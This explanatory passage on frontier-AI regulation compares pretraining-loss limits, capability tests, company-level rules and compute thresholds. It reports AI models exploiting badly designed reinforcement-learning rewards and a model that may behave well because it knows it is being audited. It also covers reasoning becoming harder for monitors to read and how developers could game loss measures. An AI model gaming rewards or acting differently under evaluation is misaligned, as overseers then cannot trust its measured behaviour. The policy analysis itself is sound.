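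Part of the difference in scale comes from how the companies divide text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p over the passage is 900 for both. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their models' losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit.

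Several people at OpenAI replied that an adjustment would not be difficult. A regulator could divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Comparing laboratories is therefore a problem for the current proposal, but probably not a lasting one.

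Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with, because pretraining loss doesn't capture its effects. Any limit on pretraining loss between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scores higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Newer Claude models reveal the same weakness in the measure. The figures come from 机器之心.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
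| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A loss limit of 0.240 would have allowed Opus 5.5 but stopped the weaker unreleased model from August. Across the whole table, though, lower loss goes with higher scores, so loss works better as a general indicator than for separating similar models.

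Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Near the end of pre-training, they normally make progressively smaller adjustments to the model's parameters, which lowers its loss. A developer could change that schedule and recover the difference in later training. It could also train the model to do something other than predict the next token, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data.

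A simpler way to raise a model's measured loss is to flatten its probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two words, gives its favourite a probability of 90 percent, and is right 90 percent of the time. Its average loss is 0.33. If the developer flattens the probabilities to 75 and 25 percent, the loss rises to 0.40, but the model still ranks the same word first and anyone can sharpen the probabilities again. The difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's next model is only 0.029, so even a small distortion could hide the improvement from one model to the next.

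In the redesign model, the constant k for loss is close to zero because customers pay for what the finished model can do and never see its pretraining loss. But a company that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme case. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z in it, because it would assign Z a probability of zero, whose logarithm is not finite. An auditor would notice that at once. To detect subtler changes, auditors might have to read the training code, or train the model a little further to bring out what the developer had hidden. Some disagreements would be honest, since a company may have good reasons to have its model predict several tokens at a time. Davidmanheim nonetheless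 thinks that, barring deliberate sabotage, loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

### A push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's last objection is that if laboratories could not lower pretraining loss, they would probably take smaller, cheaper pre-trained models and apply much more reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

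Kaplan believes this could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, artificial settings where a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning. If an environment's reward is badly designed, the model learns to earn it in unintended ways, and more training strengthens that behavior. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), another Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents.

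Anthropic also published misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that had entered the same post-training process. A lower score is better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest pre-training | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

These scores support only part of the argument. They suggest that a stronger pre-trained model learns good behaviour better from a given process, but they don't show what happens when a developer doubles the reinforcement learning on one pre-trained model, which is the change Kaplan predicts. The scores also cover only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it was being audited.

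Stronger pre-training may make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. It also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor, and thinks unrestrained reinforcement learning is the greater danger. Both risks are poorly measured, and Pachocki's proposal gives more weight to the risk from stronger pre-training.

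The prediction about substitution is better supported than the prediction about danger. Laboratories moved heavily into reinforcement learning after 2024 because it was worthwhile, even without a limit on pre-training. A limit would add to that incentive. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn current pre-trained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

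### Would a limit on loss still help?

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki had already named: comparing laboratories, the weak connection between loss and tests whose results anyone can act on, progress outside pre-training, and not knowing how low loss can go. They add that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held. If the laboratories later relaxed the limit, or one of them broke it, they could apply all the accumulated progress at once. So could someone who stole the methods. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

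Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, with a third party to judge compliance. They think delay is valuable even if some of the progress arrives later in a rush, and that the parties could correct obvious gaming as they found it. They would prefer a version that also restricts research on better pre-training methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman likes the idea less and prefers caps on computing or a delay before companies use new models.

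Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the laboratories would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Laboratories would also wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model to develop stronger AI.

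A developer that shifts from pre-training to reinforcement learning would lower the first warning but not the capability score, so this combination deals with the main substitution. It also takes much more work to run. Kaplan has not set limits for the measures, so a laboratory could agree to all of them and still disagree about when to stop.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test reflects everything that contributes to the result, including distillation, better methods and long reasoning. Its main drawback is that someone may already have stolen a copy of the finished model by the time it fails a test. Developers can test partly trained models and forecast later results from loss, but reinforcement learning makes those forecasts less reliable.

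The result also depends on how much inference the tester allows. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index score for a version allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking, and GPT-5.2's for its "xhigh" setting. A law would have to specify how much inference a tester may use. If the limit were too low, a model could pass the test but be dangerous when a user pays for more inference.

A score threshold would also create a notch. Suppose a law applied from 150 points on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.93, so only GPT-5.1 would trigger the extra duties, although the uncertainty on each score is several times the gap between them. A developer near the line could hold back a few improvements until after the test. As with American fuel-economy ratings, fine adjustment would still be possible even though the score is close to what the law targets.

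A small model trained for biology might be dangerous yet score poorly on mathematics and code, so regulators need tests for particular dangers as well as general ability. Kaplan's point about commercial cost is weaker for these tests. No customer pays for help with a biological weapon, so a company loses nothing if its model scores poorly on a test for that ability. A low score serves the law's purpose if the model really lacks the ability. But if the model has only learned to refuse, a user with access to the weights may be able to remove the refusal with a little further training, so testers need to try that too.

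The abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are also becoming harder to measure with tests, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues.

Outside checking depends on what the tester is allowed to see and publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could look at internal evidence and freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to more than one reading. A regulator with legal powers could see such evidence without publishing it, but the public would have to trust the regulator's account.

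### Regulating the company

If experiments, teachers and reinforcement learning all matter, it may be easier to regulate the company that uses them than each resulting model. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, make this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They argue that training compute has become a poorer guide now that reasoning adds so much, and that some dangers, such as weak security or a company's use of its own unreleased models, have little to do with any one model's properties. They suggest regulating companies whose spending on AI research and development reaches a threshold, such as $1 billion a year.

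A company knows its budget before it trains anything, and accountants can check what it spent. The large laboratories would find this trigger very hard to escape. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on research computing in 2025. OpenAI would have had to cut that by almost 90 percent to stay under the threshold, and more efficient methods would not make up for losing most of its research. A company could split itself into smaller ones, but a law can add together the spending of companies under common control.

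Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is weakest for small, efficient developers. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the main training run of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would have cost about $3 million. Research, staff and failed runs cost far more, but a company might still produce a strong model for well under $1 billion a year, especially by learning from larger models. The approach works best if new dangers appear first at the biggest spenders. Once small companies can reproduce those dangers, regulating a handful of large firms won't be enough, and society will also need defences against misuse.

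Revenue is even easier to check, and California already uses it to decide who has the heaviest duties. It shows who can afford to comply but not who has a dangerous model, because a well-funded laboratory can train one and sell nothing. Using revenue to exempt small businesses makes sense, but a law that relied on it alone would reward companies for keeping their strongest models to themselves.

Anthropic has proposed measuring a company's research more directly, by how much of it AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are more relevant than spending to the worry about AI that improves itself, but they are new and depend on each company's definitions. A company could lower the reported share of research done by AI by classing a project as human-led because a person approved it, without changing how the work is done.

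### Keeping compute as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is likely to fail. For example, Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train by the 6ND formula. Llama 3-8B, an open model released the next year, took about 7.2 × 10²³, less than a fifth as much. Epoch AI still scores Llama higher, at 116.6 against 111.3, though the margins of error overlap.

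Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk. A moving threshold would keep covering the leading models without new legislation. But it would rise as models improved, so a dangerous model could fall below it while remaining just as dangerous.

According to Caputo, compute suited regulators because large pre-training runs were visible and their results were roughly predictable. Efficient methods have made the results harder to predict but have done less to hide the runs. A run of 10²⁵ operations still needs many chips for a long time, and the developer has to plan it.

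A compute threshold used as Heim and Koessler's first filter can catch harmless models without doing much harm. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses most of the Claude models released in 2026. The case for a lower threshold is strong for this purpose, provided that crossing it brings only notification and a test. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $700,000 at the 2024 price, so even a threshold that low would exempt most university projects. But it would cover many more companies than the AI Office's 36 evaluation staff could examine closely, so most notifications would have to end with a quick look at standard test results.

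A rule that combines measures is also harder to avoid if exceeding the limit on any one of them triggers it. In 2022, the American export rule covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia reduced whichever measure was easier to reduce. California's heaviest duties also apply only to developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds. A rule that applied to developers with either high training compute or high research spending would still cover a large laboratory that trained more efficiently, as well as a small company that trained a very large model.

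An efficient small company could still stay below both figures. To cover such a company, the regulator needs capability results from models below the thresholds and the power to apply the rules to a particular model, as the European Commission can. Public benchmark results would help it find models like V4.1-Flash, but only after release. If the developer has published the weights by then, the regulator cannot recall every downloaded copy.
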